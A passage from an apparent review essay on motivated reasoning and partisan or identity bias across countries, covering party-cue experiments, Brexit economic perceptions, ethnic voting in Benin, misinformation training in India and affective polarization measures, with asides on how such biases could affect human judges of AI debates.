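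*Motivated Reasoning and Political Parties* (Petersen, Skov and colleagues, 2013) used response time as a measure of effort to test two explanations of how party cues work. If people use a cue to avoid thinking, they should form an opinion with less effort when they see one. If a cue makes them want to defend the party, they should need more effort, because they have to come up with arguments. In both a student sample and nationally representative samples, people took longer to answer when a party cue was present.

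This counts against the laziest kind of shortcut. But response time only shows which row of the table someone is in, and we need to know which column. The nurse might take longer because she is making up excuses for the Social Democrats or working out what their opposition implies for her patients. She might also take longer because knowing who supports a policy gives her one more thing to think about.

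Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that people relied less on party cues when they had information about the policy, but that thinking harder did not by itself reduce this reliance. This fits the idea that party cues are a shortcut, which people need less when they have the details. But according to the NOMIS Foundation, the researchers note that some people may search the details for signs of what their group would support, so people's motives remain uncertain.

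A better way to test the shortcut explanation is to give people a reason to distrust their party's judgement. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments that did this by suggesting that a party had adopted its position because of lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors. People then followed the party much less. That makes sense if they had been treating its endorsement as advice, because lobbying makes the advice less trustworthy. Loyalty alone would not obviously depend on how the party reached its position, although lobbying might also make people less proud to belong.

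But trust can also be biased. The Berlin School of Economics describes an American experiment in which 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans judged factual statements. The researchers then picked statements on which the two groups had been equally accurate and asked other participants how credible each party's supporters were on them. These participants strongly overrated their own side. Relying on people one trusts is sensible only if they deserve the trust. Azrout and de Vreese argue in *The moderating role of identification and campaign exposure in party cueing effects* that identifying with a party makes people both find it more credible and want to agree with it. If they are right, the two columns of the table partly share a cause, and no experiment will separate them completely.

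### The same facts and a different culprit

The Danish political scientist Martin Bisgaard learned more by leaving party endorsements out. In four experiments for *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (2019), people in the United States and Denmark read either good or bad news about economic growth. Government and opposition supporters changed their view of the economy in the same way, but they disagreed about who was responsible. They credited their own party for growth and blamed somebody else when the economy did badly.

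Bisgaard also showed people credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible. How persuasive they found the same argument depended heavily on whether the economic news had been good or bad. When he asked open questions that did not mention the president or the government, people came up with convenient explanations on their own.

A shortcut can't easily explain this, because no party had told people what to conclude and the arguments were the same whichever news they read. The news changed only which conclusion would make their side look good. Of the experiments on parties described here, this one comes closest to showing biased evaluation in a multiparty country.

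Prior belief could still explain the effect. Someone who honestly thinks the government is competent should suspect another cause when the economy shrinks, and will then find it more plausible that governments have little control over growth. To find out how much of the effect this explains, researchers would have to measure people's confidence in the government before they read the news.

Little and Nunnari's test of order, by contrast, suggested that Americans treat party endorsements as information. Both results could be right, since people may take their party's advice on an unfamiliar ballot proposition much as they would take a friend's, but defend the party when its own record is in question. Repeating the test of order in Denmark would show whether endorsements work the same way there.

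Bisgaard's result means that judges of an AI debate may agree on the figures but not on what caused them. For example, two judges could accept the same fall in growth and still disagree about whether the government's budget was responsible.

### Supplied and existing party conflict

Sweden had the largest cue effect in the seven-country experiment, yet Swedes on the left and right hardly differ in their beliefs about the causes of climate change. These findings are compatible because the experiment supplied the party conflict. Immediately before asking people for their opinion of a plan, Flores and colleagues told them that either Löfven or Kristersson supported it. A climate survey gives no such cue, so it can only pick up the effects of what people have already heard, and the leaders of Europe's mainstream parties have largely agreed on climate change.

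Suppose that in two countries, hearing the parties disagree about an issue moves their supporters 0.6 points apart. In the first country, 80% of people have heard such a disagreement, so the average gap is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 points. In the second, only 10% have, so the gap is 0.06 points. A survey would find a gap eight times as large in the first country, even though people in both countries respond to their parties in the same way. This is only a sketch, because real gaps also depend on people's values and on how often they hear the message.

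The averages from the seven countries fit this explanation. People on the left rated the plans 0.99 and people on the right 0.85, regardless of who proposed them, a difference of 0.14 points. Changing the name on a plan shifted its rating by about twice as much.

Existing conflict can also make a cue effect look smaller than it is. People who already know where the parties stand learn little from a name on a plan. Flores and colleagues chose the pandemic partly because opinion about a new virus was not yet polarized, but Pennycook and colleagues had found a clear political gap in the United States by March 2020. By August, many Americans must have known roughly what Trump and Biden thought about lockdowns. This may have reduced the American cue effect, and could help explain why the effect was so much larger for vaccine sharing, a newer subject, although the election is at least as good an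 explanation.

Similar cue effects therefore show that people who seem united on an issue could divide over it if their parties did, not that people in different countries are equally partisan about everything. In an AI debate, Swedish judges might have no party reason to prefer either answer to a question about carbon emissions until one of the AI systems mentions that the Social Democrats support its side. Keeping party names out of the debate would prevent that, but American judges would probably know which answer their party supported anyway.

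## Identities other than left and right: Brexit, religion, ethnicity, race and gender

A political party is only one of the groups people may want to protect. If the theory of identity-protective cognition is right, people should be biased in favor of whichever of their groups are politically important in their country, such as their side in a referendum, their religion or their ethnic group. Studies in Britain, India and Benin broadly support this, and the one from Benin comes closest to showing biased evaluation of evidence. A Swedish study of gender and risk is less informative because it compared people's beliefs without giving them any evidence to evaluate.

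### Leavers and Remainers

In June 2016, Britain voted narrowly to leave the European Union. Both main parties had many Leave and Remain voters, so the referendum created a division that cut across party lines. Sorace and Hobolt (2020), in *A Tale of Two Peoples*, examined whether it also changed how people saw the economy. They used the British Election Study, which surveyed a panel of about 30,000 people in each of 14 rounds between 2014 and 2018.

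Before the referendum, people on the two sides gave much the same answers about how the economy had done over the past 12 months, after adjusting for party, education, income, gender and age. By the end of 2016, Remainers were 0.42 points more pessimistic on a five-point scale than people who had taken no side, and Leavers were 0.24 points more optimistic. For comparison, supporters of the governing Conservatives were about 0.4 points more optimistic than people without a party. Even Conservatives who favoured Remain became more pessimistic, although their party was in power. On a second question, about whether the economy was getting better or worse, the two sides split within weeks of the vote. The gap later narrowed somewhat but was still there in May 2018.

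People who became pessimistic might have switched to Remain afterwards, which would produce the same gap without any bias. Sorace and Hobolt checked this by classifying people by the vote they reported just after the referendum, and the results did not change. The two camps may also have heard different things, which is harder to rule out. The pound fell sharply after the vote while employment stayed high, so an honest person could have found support for either view.

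Perceptions of immigration also changed. Sorace wrote in a 2018 blog post that Leavers and Remainers had disagreed starkly about the level of immigration before the referendum, and that Leavers afterwards thought it was lower. Britain had not yet left, and actual immigration had changed little. Leavers probably started with the higher estimates, in which case this shift would have brought the two camps closer together. A gap between identity groups can therefore shrink because one side has started to believe what suits it.

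In July 2018, Sorace and Hobolt ran an experiment with 3,267 Britons. They asked people to guess where Britain's growth rate ranked among 34 developed countries, with 1 as the best. The correct answer was 32. Before guessing, some people were asked whether they thought of themselves as a Leaver, a Remainer or neither, some read that annual growth was 1.2%, the slowest since 2012, some got both, and some got neither. Of those asked about their identity, 82% chose a side. The table gives the average guesses, calculated from the coefficients in the researchers' model.

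| Before guessing | Remainers | Leavers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| Identity question | 18.0 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Growth figure | 18.5 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Both | 18.3 | 13.8 | 4.5 |

The identity question doubled the gap, and the increase has a margin of error of about 1.7 ranks. Sorace and Hobolt decided at random who would get the question, so differences in what people had read or believed beforehand can't explain the increase. The question might have reminded people of Brexit itself, and so of its possible effects on growth, rather than of their group. People may also have given the answer that suited their side without quite believing it, since nobody paid them for accuracy. Either way, researchers who ask judges about their political identity just before an AI debate may change the verdicts.

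Thinking about their identity moved Remainers slightly closer to the truth and Leavers further from it. Group loyalty can make people more accurate when the group happens to be right, so researchers who test only questions where the facts favour one side can mistake loyalty for good judgement.

Sorace and Hobolt go too far in treating the growth figure's failure to close the gap as a sign that people processed it selectively. Both camps became more pessimistic after reading it, Remainers by 1.7 ranks and Leavers by 1.4. Unbiased people who start from different beliefs would also move in parallel like this. The figure didn't cover other countries, so nobody could work out the ranking from it. The estimate is also imprecise enough that the information might have closed almost half of the original gap.

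The researchers attribute the gap to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with what one has done. Someone who voted Remain because they thought leaving would hurt the economy has a reason to see damage. In the panel, the gap appeared mainly among people who had voted, even when the researchers compared only people who knew a lot about the EU. But a person could want to justify their own vote without caring what other Remainers think. People who voted probably also identified more strongly with their side, so the panel can't separate this motive from identity protection.

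### Party and religion in Bihar

Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, found that supporters of India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) responded differently from other people to a lesson in spotting false news, although political scientists have generally regarded Indian voters' attachments to the country's many parties as weak.

Her interviewers visited 1,224 people at home in Gaya, a city in the northern state of Bihar, during the May 2019 general election. Two-thirds of them received up to an hour of training. The interviewers taught them to trace a photograph's origin by searching for it online and to use a fact-checking website, and explained why four political stories then in circulation were untrue. Half of the trained group heard about stories that favoured the BJP, and half about stories that hurt it. The remaining third of participants learned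 about plastic pollution instead. About two weeks later, after the vote but before the count, the interviewers returned and asked everyone to judge 14 stories, 12 of which were false.

On average, the training made no detectable difference. But Badrinathan found that it helped people who did not support the BJP to recognise 0.28 more of the six false stories that favoured the party. Trained BJP supporters recognised 0.14 fewer of these stories than untrained ones. The pattern for anti-BJP stories was weaker and not significant, though few people believed most of those stories already, which left little room for improvement.

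These effects are small. People recognised 9.9 of the 12 false stories on average, and the effect of training differed between the two groups by only 0.4 of a story. Untrained BJP supporters were better than others at recognising the pro-BJP stories as false. Their higher starting point could explain why they gained less from the training, but not why they got worse.

Badrinathan attributes the result to motivated reasoning and cites Kahan's theory. Distrust of the fact-checkers could also explain it. If BJP supporters thought the fact-checkers were hostile to their party, hearing a story debunked might have made them more inclined to believe the next one. The improvement among other people is ambiguous too, as Badrinathan points out, because calling a pro-BJP story false also suits an opponent of the BJP. Because 12 of the 14 stories were false, someone who only became more suspicious of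 anything favourable to the party would have looked like a better judge.

It is also unclear which identity the BJP supporters were protecting. The BJP is a Hindu nationalist party, and some of the stories, such as the claim that cow urine cures cancer, concerned religion as much as politics. Many Hindus regard killing cows as sacrilege, and rumours that Muslims have slaughtered cows or stored beef have led to lynchings. A Hindu who defends such a story might be protecting a political identity, a religious one or both.

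Badrinathan's analysis can't separate party from religion. About 84% of the participants were Hindu and 68% supported the BJP, so up to half of the 32% who didn't support it could have belonged to other religions. Comparing BJP supporters with everyone else may therefore partly compare Hindus with Muslims. A better comparison would be between Hindus who support the BJP and Hindus who don't, which would hold religion constant. The second group made up at least 15% of the sample, though that might have been too small.

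The participants were also unusual for Bihar. They had to have their own phone with WhatsApp, which ruled out four-fifths of the households the interviewers approached. As a result, 91% were men and half were 24 or younger.

A later experiment in the same state had more success. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2024) worked with a government agency to give schoolchildren four months of classes about health misinformation. The study covered 583 villages and about 13,500 students, and those offered the classes became significantly better at telling true information from false. The topic may have helped, since a false cure usually has less to do with party politics than an election rumour does. But these participants were also younger and had far more teaching, so comparing the two experiments can't show that the first failed because of politics.

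### Politicians of one's own ethnic group in Benin

In Benin, in West Africa, ethnicity matters a great deal in elections. Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing or Reinforcing In-Group Preferences?*, studied whether voters there treat news about a politician differently when they share the politician's ethnic group. Before the 2015 National Assembly elections, they showed a video in randomly chosen villages and urban neighbourhoods about the local deputy's record, including attendance at sessions and committees. According to Purohit's summary in *Examining Ethnicity-Based Voting Under High & Low Information Settings in Benin*, an average of 47 people saw the video in each of these places. The researchers interviewed 3,419 people both before and after the election and collected official polling-station results.

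Adida and colleagues compared three explanations of why people vote for members of their own group. The first is that voters use ethnicity as a shortcut for judging quality when they know little else about a candidate, so information about performance should affect everybody in the same way. The second, which they describe as dominant among scholars of African politics, is that voters expect a politician to favour his or her own group, so other groups have little reason to care whether the politician is any good. The third is motivated reasoning, in which people accept news only when it makes their own group look good or another group look bad. The table shows what each explanation predicts about support for the deputy.

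| | Own group, good record | Own group, bad record | Other group, good record | Other group, bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for quality | Rises | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Expected favours | Rises | Falls | No change | No change |
| Motivated reasoning | Rises | No change | No change | Falls |
| Result | Rises | No change | No change | Falls |

The result matched motivated reasoning, both in the interviews and in the official vote counts, which can't be skewed by people telling an interviewer what sounds right. The researchers also tested people's memory immediately after the video. Members of the deputy's own group recalled a good record more accurately than other people did, and a bad record less accurately.

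Prior belief explains this pattern less easily than it explains most of the others. People who already think well of their deputy should learn little from good news, because they expected it, and more from bad news, which surprises them. In Benin, the deputy's own group did the opposite. According to Purohit, the results also stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for people's prior beliefs about the deputy's performance. People might still have doubted the video when it contradicted what they were sure of, and information that fits people's beliefs may be easier to remember.

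The experiment randomised who saw a video but not who shared the deputy's ethnicity. People who shared it may have differed from others in other ways, such as by supporting the deputy's party. Adida and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for party, education, poverty and other factors. The researchers also couldn't randomise whether the news was good or bad, because it had to be true. The good and bad news was therefore about different deputies in different places, unlike the two versions of Kahan's gun-ban table.

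The Benin experiment was also one of six that researchers coordinated so they could pool the results. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) analysed 24,007 observations from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and two projects in Uganda. Good news raised the incumbent's vote by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (margin of error −2.0 to 3.2), and bad news raised it by an estimated 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. No single experiment, including the one in Benin, showed a clear effect of either kind of news on people's reported votes.

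An average near zero doesn't contradict the ethnic pattern. If half the voters share the deputy's ethnicity, and good news raises support by 6 points among them and not at all among the rest, the average effect is 3 points. Even the pooled data could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more, so they could miss this one. But subgroup patterns deserve more suspicion when the average is null, because a dataset contains many subgroups and some will differ by chance. Adida and colleagues reduced this risk by recording in advance their plan to compare people by ethnicity. The result is strong, but it comes from a single experiment that nobody has yet repeated on a similar scale.

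In *When Does Information Influence Voters?* (Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2019), the same team also argues that voters act on information about a deputy's record only if they care about that record and believe that others in the constituency do too. Where a community can lose government resources by voting the wrong way, a voter gains little by being the only one to reward a good legislator. Ignoring the information can then be sensible, without any misjudgement of the evidence. This might explain muted responses in general, but it would explain the ethnic pattern only if people expected their neighbours to react differently depending on the deputy's ethnicity. It also wouldn't explain why people remembered the videos differently.

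### Party and ethnicity elsewhere in Africa

Ethnicity shapes political judgement more in some African countries than in others. In a dissertation covering 16 countries, Primus found that it had a robust and stable influence on how people rated the government's performance in only three: Ghana, South Africa and Malawi. People who lacked basic necessities tended to judge office holders harshly, even those from their own party or ethnic group. Following the news or being interested in politics did not reduce the bias. This is further evidence against the idea that better-informed people judge more fairly, though it doesn't show that they judge less fairly.

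Party can also matter in its own right. *Finding partisanship where we least expect it* (2016), a study of Uganda, argues that party loyalty in Africa is a meaningful identity, as in older democracies, rather than weak or merely a stand-in for ethnicity. In *Partisanship in a Young Democracy* (2021), Stoecker used Ghana's changes of government in 2008 and 2016 to measure how much party supporters differed in a wide range of perceptions, and concluded that partisanship there is strong and leads to motivated reasoning. However, Adida and colleagues cite an experiment in urban Ghana by Conroy-Krutz and Moehler that found no partisan motivated reasoning in people's responses to what they heard in the media.

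The two Ghanaian findings may conflict less than they seem to. If a new government sends roads and jobs to its supporters, they will correctly report that things have improved. Researchers can't easily tell such accurate reports from wishful ones in a survey, but they can in an experiment that gives everyone the same broadcast.

More recent work on the continent still relies on surveys. Hern (2026), in *Partisanship, Party Systems, and Understandings of Democracy Across Africa*, argues that party loyalty influences whether people think of democracy as a set of procedures or in terms of the results it delivers, and that this effect depends on how parties compete in each country. Judges of a debate about whether a country is democratic could agree on every fact and still choose different answers, because people with different party loyalties may mean different things by the word.

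### White men and risk

Surveys in the United States have repeatedly found that white men rate a wide range of hazards as less dangerous than women and people of colour do. Researchers call this the white male effect, but the name is misleading because most white men rate risks much as other people do. In *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz found that the difference came mainly from about 30% of white men, who rated risks as extremely low.

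A minority of that size can easily produce a difference in averages. Suppose women rate a hazard at 3 on average, 70% of white men do too, and the other 30% rate it at 1. The average for white men is then 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1), although most of them are as worried as women are.

In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan and four colleagues offered an explanation based on a study of 1,800 people. They found that the sceptical men tended to have hierarchical and individualistic worldviews. They argue that these men reject warnings about activities central to their identity. For instance, a man who owes his standing to running a factory has more to lose than most people if his neighbours start to see factories as dangerous. Kahan later wrote that there "really isn't" a white male effect, only one among white men with these values. He also considers biological explanations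 weak, partly because they can't account for why men from minorities are more concerned.

The explanation fits the data, but it is an interpretation of a difference between identity groups. Participants reported how dangerous they thought various things were, and their answers varied with their values, race and gender. Some may have had good reasons to differ. A person who lives beside a busy road or can't afford to move away from a polluting plant faces more risk than someone who can afford to live elsewhere.

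Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, looked for the white male effect in Sweden because men and women there are relatively equal. In a national survey of 1,472 people in the winter of 2005, they found no significant difference in risk perception between men and women, but people with a foreign background perceived more risk than native Swedes. They concluded that inequality produces such differences in risk perception, and proposed calling them a "societal inequality effect".

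Their result is reasonably informative about the average. If the sample was about half men and half women, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, so a large gap would have shown up. But the average could still hide a small group of very sceptical men. If one Swedish man in ten rated risks a full standard deviation lower than everyone else, that would lower the men's average by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

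In a later analysis of Swedish surveys from 2005 to 2008, Olofsson and Öhman (2015) found that the gender difference depends on the type of risk. Men rated familiar risks and especially frightening ones lower than women did, but gave higher ratings to risks that people can control. These opposite differences can cancel out when researchers average across hazards. Gender still mattered less than in the American studies, and men don't appear to be indifferent to danger in general.

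The Swedish findings suggest that being a man doesn't make people dismiss risks in every country. This fits both Kahan's theory, which holds that men dismiss risks only when a warning threatens something their standing depends on, and Olofsson and Rashid's explanation based on inequality. A study could test between the two by giving Swedish men evidence about an activity that matters to some of them, such as hunting, and checking whether they judge the evidence more harshly when it shows the activity is dangerous. Swedes can evaluate evidence with a bias, since those who identified with the nation and those who identified with the world interpreted the refugee table differently.

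### Which identities matter

In most of these studies, the researchers chose an identity they already knew was important. Their results show that bias can follow identities other than party, but not that it follows only the important ones. Britain comes nearest to a proper test, because researchers could observe the country before and after a new division became important. India comes second, but party and religion are hard to separate there. A stronger test would measure several identities in the same people, give everyone the same evidence, and check whether the identity that divides the country most also predicts the largest bias.

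| Case | Identity | What the study shows |
|---|---|---|
| Benin (Adida and colleagues) | Ethnic group | Biased evaluation, in one large experiment |
| India (Badrinathan) | Support for the BJP, overlapping with religion | Some sign of biased evaluation, though distrust could explain it |
| Britain, 2018 experiment (Sorace and Hobolt) | Leave or Remain | Thinking about identity changes reported beliefs, but no clear bias in using new information |
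| Britain, 2014–18 panel (Sorace and Hobolt) | Leave or Remain | An identity gap that opened after the referendum |
| Ghana (Stoecker) | Party | An identity gap that may partly reflect real differences in treatment |
| United States (Kahan and colleagues, 2007) | Race, gender and worldview | An identity gap |
| Sweden (Olofsson and Rashid) | Gender and foreign background | No overall gap by gender, and a gap by background |

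## Whether party systems and hostility between parties explain the differences

The results don't cleanly separate the United States from other countries. Americans disagree by ideology about the causes of climate change far more than Swedes do, but Swedes showed a large bias when reading a table about refugees and, among people in seven countries, responded most to party cues. Canadians split over COVID-19 almost as much as Americans did, while Britons split less. An explanation based on party systems or hostility between parties has to account for all these results, and testing it requires a measure of hostility that works where people may have a dozen parties to like or dislike.

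### Measuring hostility towards many parties

In a two-party country, researchers can ask people to rate both parties and subtract one rating from the other. But the Dutch parliament had 13 parties in early 2021, and a Dutch voter might love one of them, like two more and detest only one. Wagner (2020), in *Affective polarization in multiparty systems*, proposed measuring how widely a person's ratings are spread, with large parties counting for more than small ones:

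spread = √[ Σ share × (rating − mean)² ]

The rating is the person's score for a party, from 0 to 10, and the share is that party's share of the vote. The mean is the person's average rating, weighted by vote share, and Σ is the sum over all parties.

Suppose someone rates four parties 9, 7, 2 and 1, and the parties won 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% of the vote. The mean rating, weighted by vote share, is 4.9. The squared distances from it are 16.81, 4.41, 8.41 and 15.21, and their weighted average is 11.49. The spread is the square root of that, about 3.4. Someone who rates two equally large parties 9 and 1 has a mean of 5 and a spread of 4.0.

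Both people feel equally warm towards their favourite party and equally cold towards the one they like least. The four-party voter scores lower because their feelings about the other two parties are milder. They also score lower, at 5.9 compared with 8.0 for the two-party voter, if researchers subtract the average rating of all other parties from the rating of the favourite. A lower score is reasonable as a measure of how many opponents a person has, but it could mislead anyone who wants to know how that person will treat a claim linked to the party they detest.

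Wagner tried several such formulas and found that the choice of formula made little difference to how countries compared. Which parties a survey asks about can matter more. *Measuring affective polarization in multiparty systems* compared full and shortened questionnaires in 39 countries and found that asking about three to five parties is enough if they are large and politically varied. In the Netherlands, the least accurate set of four parties consisted of small ones with similar positions.

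### Levels and trends

Affective polarization is strong in the United States and in many other democracies. Gidron, Adams and Horne (2020), in *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective*, compared Americans with 19 other Western publics and concluded that the American level is not extreme. In an earlier analysis of 76 election surveys from 1996 to 2015, Gidron and colleagues had found only a handful of countries with notably less hostility than the United States. Wagner's measure puts the United States below most of the 51 countries in his data, including Sweden and Ireland. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) lists the Netherlands, Belgium, Japan and the Philippines as examples of low affective polarization, and Türkiye, Hungary and Kenya as examples of high.

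These comparisons may understate how hostile Americans are now. Hostility in the United States was still rising quickly after 2015, so an average over the previous two decades is out of date. Wagner's averages also include people who support no party and so have no party identity to protect. He found that the difference in affective polarization between people with and without a party was larger in the United States than anywhere else. In August 2020, Flores and colleagues found above-average hostility in the United States, though slightly less than in Sweden.

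The evidence on trends is less favourable to the United States. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys from 12 countries, going back about four decades. They subtracted people's average rating of other parties from their rating of their own, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States the difference rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The table shows the estimated change per decade in eight of the countries, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

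| | Whole period | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 (3.7 to 7.5) | 9.3 (5.2 to 13.3) |
| Switzerland | 5.1 (−2.4 to 12.6) | 0.4 (−23.9 to 24.7) |
| Denmark | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.1) | 3.4 (−2.9 to 9.6) |
| Canada | 1.5 (−0.7 to 3.8) | 4.7 (−0.5 to 10.0) |
| Australia | −0.5 (−2.8 to 1.7) | 0.5 (−3.5 to 4.6) |
| Britain | −1.1 (−7.8 to 5.6) | −0.1 (−11.6 to 11.5) |
| Sweden | −3.0 (−5.8 to −0.2) | 3.4 (−4.2 to 11.1) |
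| Germany | −3.7 (−4.3 to −3.1) | −2.4 (−3.9 to −0.9) |

The United States had the steepest rise, but its lead over Switzerland is well within the margin of error and disappears when Boxell and colleagues convert every survey to a five-point scale. The estimated trends since 2000 are positive in ten of the 12 countries, though most are very imprecise. Sweden's long-term fall comes from the years before 2000.

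A stable difference between ratings can also hide growing dislike. Suppose people rate their own party 8 and other parties 4, and twenty years later rate them 7 and 3. The difference is still 4, but people like their own party less and dislike the others more. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, found a shift of this kind in data from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. In most of the countries, people may be no more polarized than before, but dislike makes up more of the polarization. In recent elections, dislike was stronger than affection in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States.

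Affective polarization is lower than in the United States in some countries and higher in others. Over the past four decades it has risen less abroad, at least in the dozen rich democracies with long records. *Affective polarization and coalition signals* says that other countries saw no similar rise partly because people there had always disliked their opponents.

### Party as an identity where there are many parties

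*The tie that divides* (Westwood, Iyengar and colleagues, 2018) found that people in Britain, the United States, Belgium and Spain discriminated against supporters of rival parties more than against members of other religious, linguistic, ethnic or regional groups. This was true even where those social divisions were deep and had caused long political conflicts. These findings count against the idea that a multiparty system protects people from bias because voters there treat parties as mere options on a ballot.

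Trust games provide similar evidence. One player decides how much of a stake to send to another, the researchers triple that amount, and the other player decides how much to send back. LSE's *Mind the partisan trust gap* reports that people send more to supporters of their own party than to supporters of a rival one in Mexico, El Salvador, Chile, Uruguay, Spain, Portugal and South Africa, as well as in the United States. Flores and colleagues also cite research from Italy, Sweden and Britain in which party identification predicted better than ideology how far people go to defend their party.

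Although none of these studies asked people to evaluate evidence, they show that the motive for bias exists in multiparty countries, at least among people who identify with a party. Europe may have fewer of these people. *Affective polarization in Europe* notes that party identification is generally declining there and that some people identify with more than one party. A multiparty country could therefore have partisans as committed as American partisans and still show a small average bias.

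### The number of parties

If bias depends on the number of parties, it should be weaker in multiparty countries, because a concession to another party does less to help a person's main opponent. Some evidence fits this. Westwood and colleagues found that people most distrust the parties furthest from them ideologically, so having a friendly neighbouring party should soften the conflict. Gidron and colleagues found less hostility in countries whose institutions make parties share power, and more in those with majoritarian elections. But part of this link may result from how they measured hostility, because they averaged a voter's dislike of all other parties, and that average falls whenever the voter likes a second party.

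The results on beliefs and evidence fit this explanation poorly. Cue effects were largest in Sweden and Italy and almost absent in Britain, the reverse of the prediction. The ideological gap over climate change was also as small in Britain as in Sweden. In Bisgaard's experiments, Danes shifted the blame for bad economic news much as Americans did.

A defender of this explanation could reply that Sweden's eight parties formed two camps, so Swedes effectively chose between two sides. That is plausible, but it explains the differences by the number of camps rather than the number of parties. Researchers would need to count the camps before seeing the results. Otherwise they could explain a large bias in any multiparty country by deciding afterwards that it had two camps.

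Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that supporters of a small party will judge evidence that helps a likely coalition partner nearly as generously as evidence that helps their own party, and will be much harsher on evidence that helps the opposing camp. Researchers could test this within a single country.

### Hostility between parties

Hostility between parties explains the differences better than party systems do, at least for party cues. Flores and colleagues found that each additional point of warmth towards whoever proposed a pandemic plan was associated with about 0.20 points more support for the plan. Their cue effect adds together the preferences of the left and the right, so if warmth worked the same way everywhere and nothing else mattered, the effect in each country should be roughly 0.4 times the difference between people's warmth towards their own politicians and towards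 the other side's.

This rough calculation predicts an effect of 1.2 for Sweden, where the actual effect was 1.13, and about 0.9 for Italy, where it was 1.05. Brazil had the least hostility and a predicted effect of 0.5, which is consistent with its near-average result. Britain is the clear exception, with a predicted effect of 0.9 and an actual effect of 0.04. The test is lenient, because all the predictions lie between 0.5 and 1.2 and the margin of error for a single country is about 0.4. The link between warmth and support is also only a correlation, and people may feel warmly towards politicians because they expect to like their plans.

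Hostility between parties explains much less well why the same people divide over one question and not another. Swedes were as hostile toward opposing parties as Americans were in 2020, yet their beliefs about the causes of climate change hardly followed ideology in 2016. Within the United States, hostility can't explain why the public fought over climate change and not over the ozone layer. Hostility also changes too slowly to explain divides that open or widen within months. The American gap in false beliefs about COVID-19 grew by more than half between March and December 2020, while affective polarization had been rising by less than one point a year on a 100-point scale. The divide between British Leavers and Remainers over the economy opened within months and cut across the parties.

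The distinctive prediction of the hostility explanation is that, in any country, the people who dislike the other side most will show the most bias, on every question that the parties dispute. An experiment could also test the explanation by reducing people's hostility and measuring whether they then read a table of data that goes against their party's position more accurately. A correlation between hostility and bias is weaker evidence, because a strong attachment to the party could cause both.

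### Conflict over the particular issue

Politicians' behaviour explains the differences between issues better. If people learn from party leaders which factual claims their side accepts, they should divide along party lines on issues where leaders disagree, but not where they agree. This fits the contrast between climate change and the ozone layer in the United States, and between American and British beliefs about COVID-19. It also explains how Swedes could be nearly united on the causes of climate change and still respond strongly when researchers put a party leader's name on a plan.

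Conflict between politicians may also contribute to the hostility itself. Of the eight factors Boxell and colleagues examined, including inequality, online news and immigration, the trend in polarization between politicians had the clearest link with the trend in hostility among voters (p = 0.011), though politicians may be responding to their voters. The subject of the disagreement seems to matter more than its size. Gidron and colleagues found no consistent link between hostility and the overall ideological distance between parties, but their 2020 book reports more hostility where politicians clash over cultural questions such as immigration and national identity.

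An experiment supports the causal claim, though the effect was tiny. In *Beyond Observational Relationships* (Gidron, Adams and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 11,001 people in ten Western countries to write about party disagreements on cultural issues, party disagreements on economic issues, or where they would like to go on holiday. Writing about either kind of disagreement lowered trust in opposing parties' supporters by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. In the cultural group, people who brought up immigration were more distrustful than similar people in the holiday group, and those on the right accounted for the entire difference. This comparison is less secure than the main result because participants chose whether to mention immigration. Years of political argument might also have a much larger effect than a few minutes of writing.

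Disagreement between parties explains Canada least well, because its public divided over the pandemic while its politicians largely agreed. European voters also divide over climate change more than the leaders of their mainstream parties do. In the 2006 Danish experiment, people favoured their own party's spokesman about as much on an issue the parties largely agreed about as on one they disputed.

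Most of the supporting evidence concerns identity gaps, which can arise without biased evaluation. To show that political conflict creates biased evaluation, researchers would have to give people the same evidence before and after an issue becomes political. If this explanation is right, the bias would appear only afterwards, even though the country's party system and general level of hostility had stayed the same.

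Hostility and conflict over an issue may also work together. Conflict could determine which facts people associate with their side, and hostility could determine how much they mind conceding that their side is wrong about them. Americans would then be unusual mainly in how many factual questions their parties have fought over. This combined explanation fits more of the cases than either explanation alone, but it is also more flexible, so it needs a stricter test.

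### Differences in measurement and samples

Some of the apparent differences between countries probably come from how the studies were done. The Swedish refugee analysis left out people in the middle of the identity scale, Nurse and Grant recruited Australians from opposite extremes, and the Queensland survey was too small to detect weak links in most countries.

Even changing the survey question can noticeably change the estimated trend. Boxell and colleagues compared two questions about feelings towards parties that American surveys had asked in the same years. The estimated trends differed by 1.2 points per decade, compared with a trend of 6.4 points per decade. The difference could be due to chance, but it is as large as the estimated long-term change in Britain.

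Differences in measurement can't fully explain why identity gaps and the effects of party cues vary between countries, because countries sometimes differ even when researchers use the same questions, the same kind of sample and the same topic. Americans and Britons differed on the same COVID-19 survey, Swedes and Britons in the same party-cue experiment, and Americans and Swedes on the same climate questionnaire.

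For biased evaluation of numerical evidence, though, it remains a serious possibility that Americans don't differ from people elsewhere. The experiments outside the United States used different topics, measures of identity and samples, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more or less biased Americans are. It would be premature to look for a political cause before establishing that there is a difference.

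### Why comparing countries can't settle it

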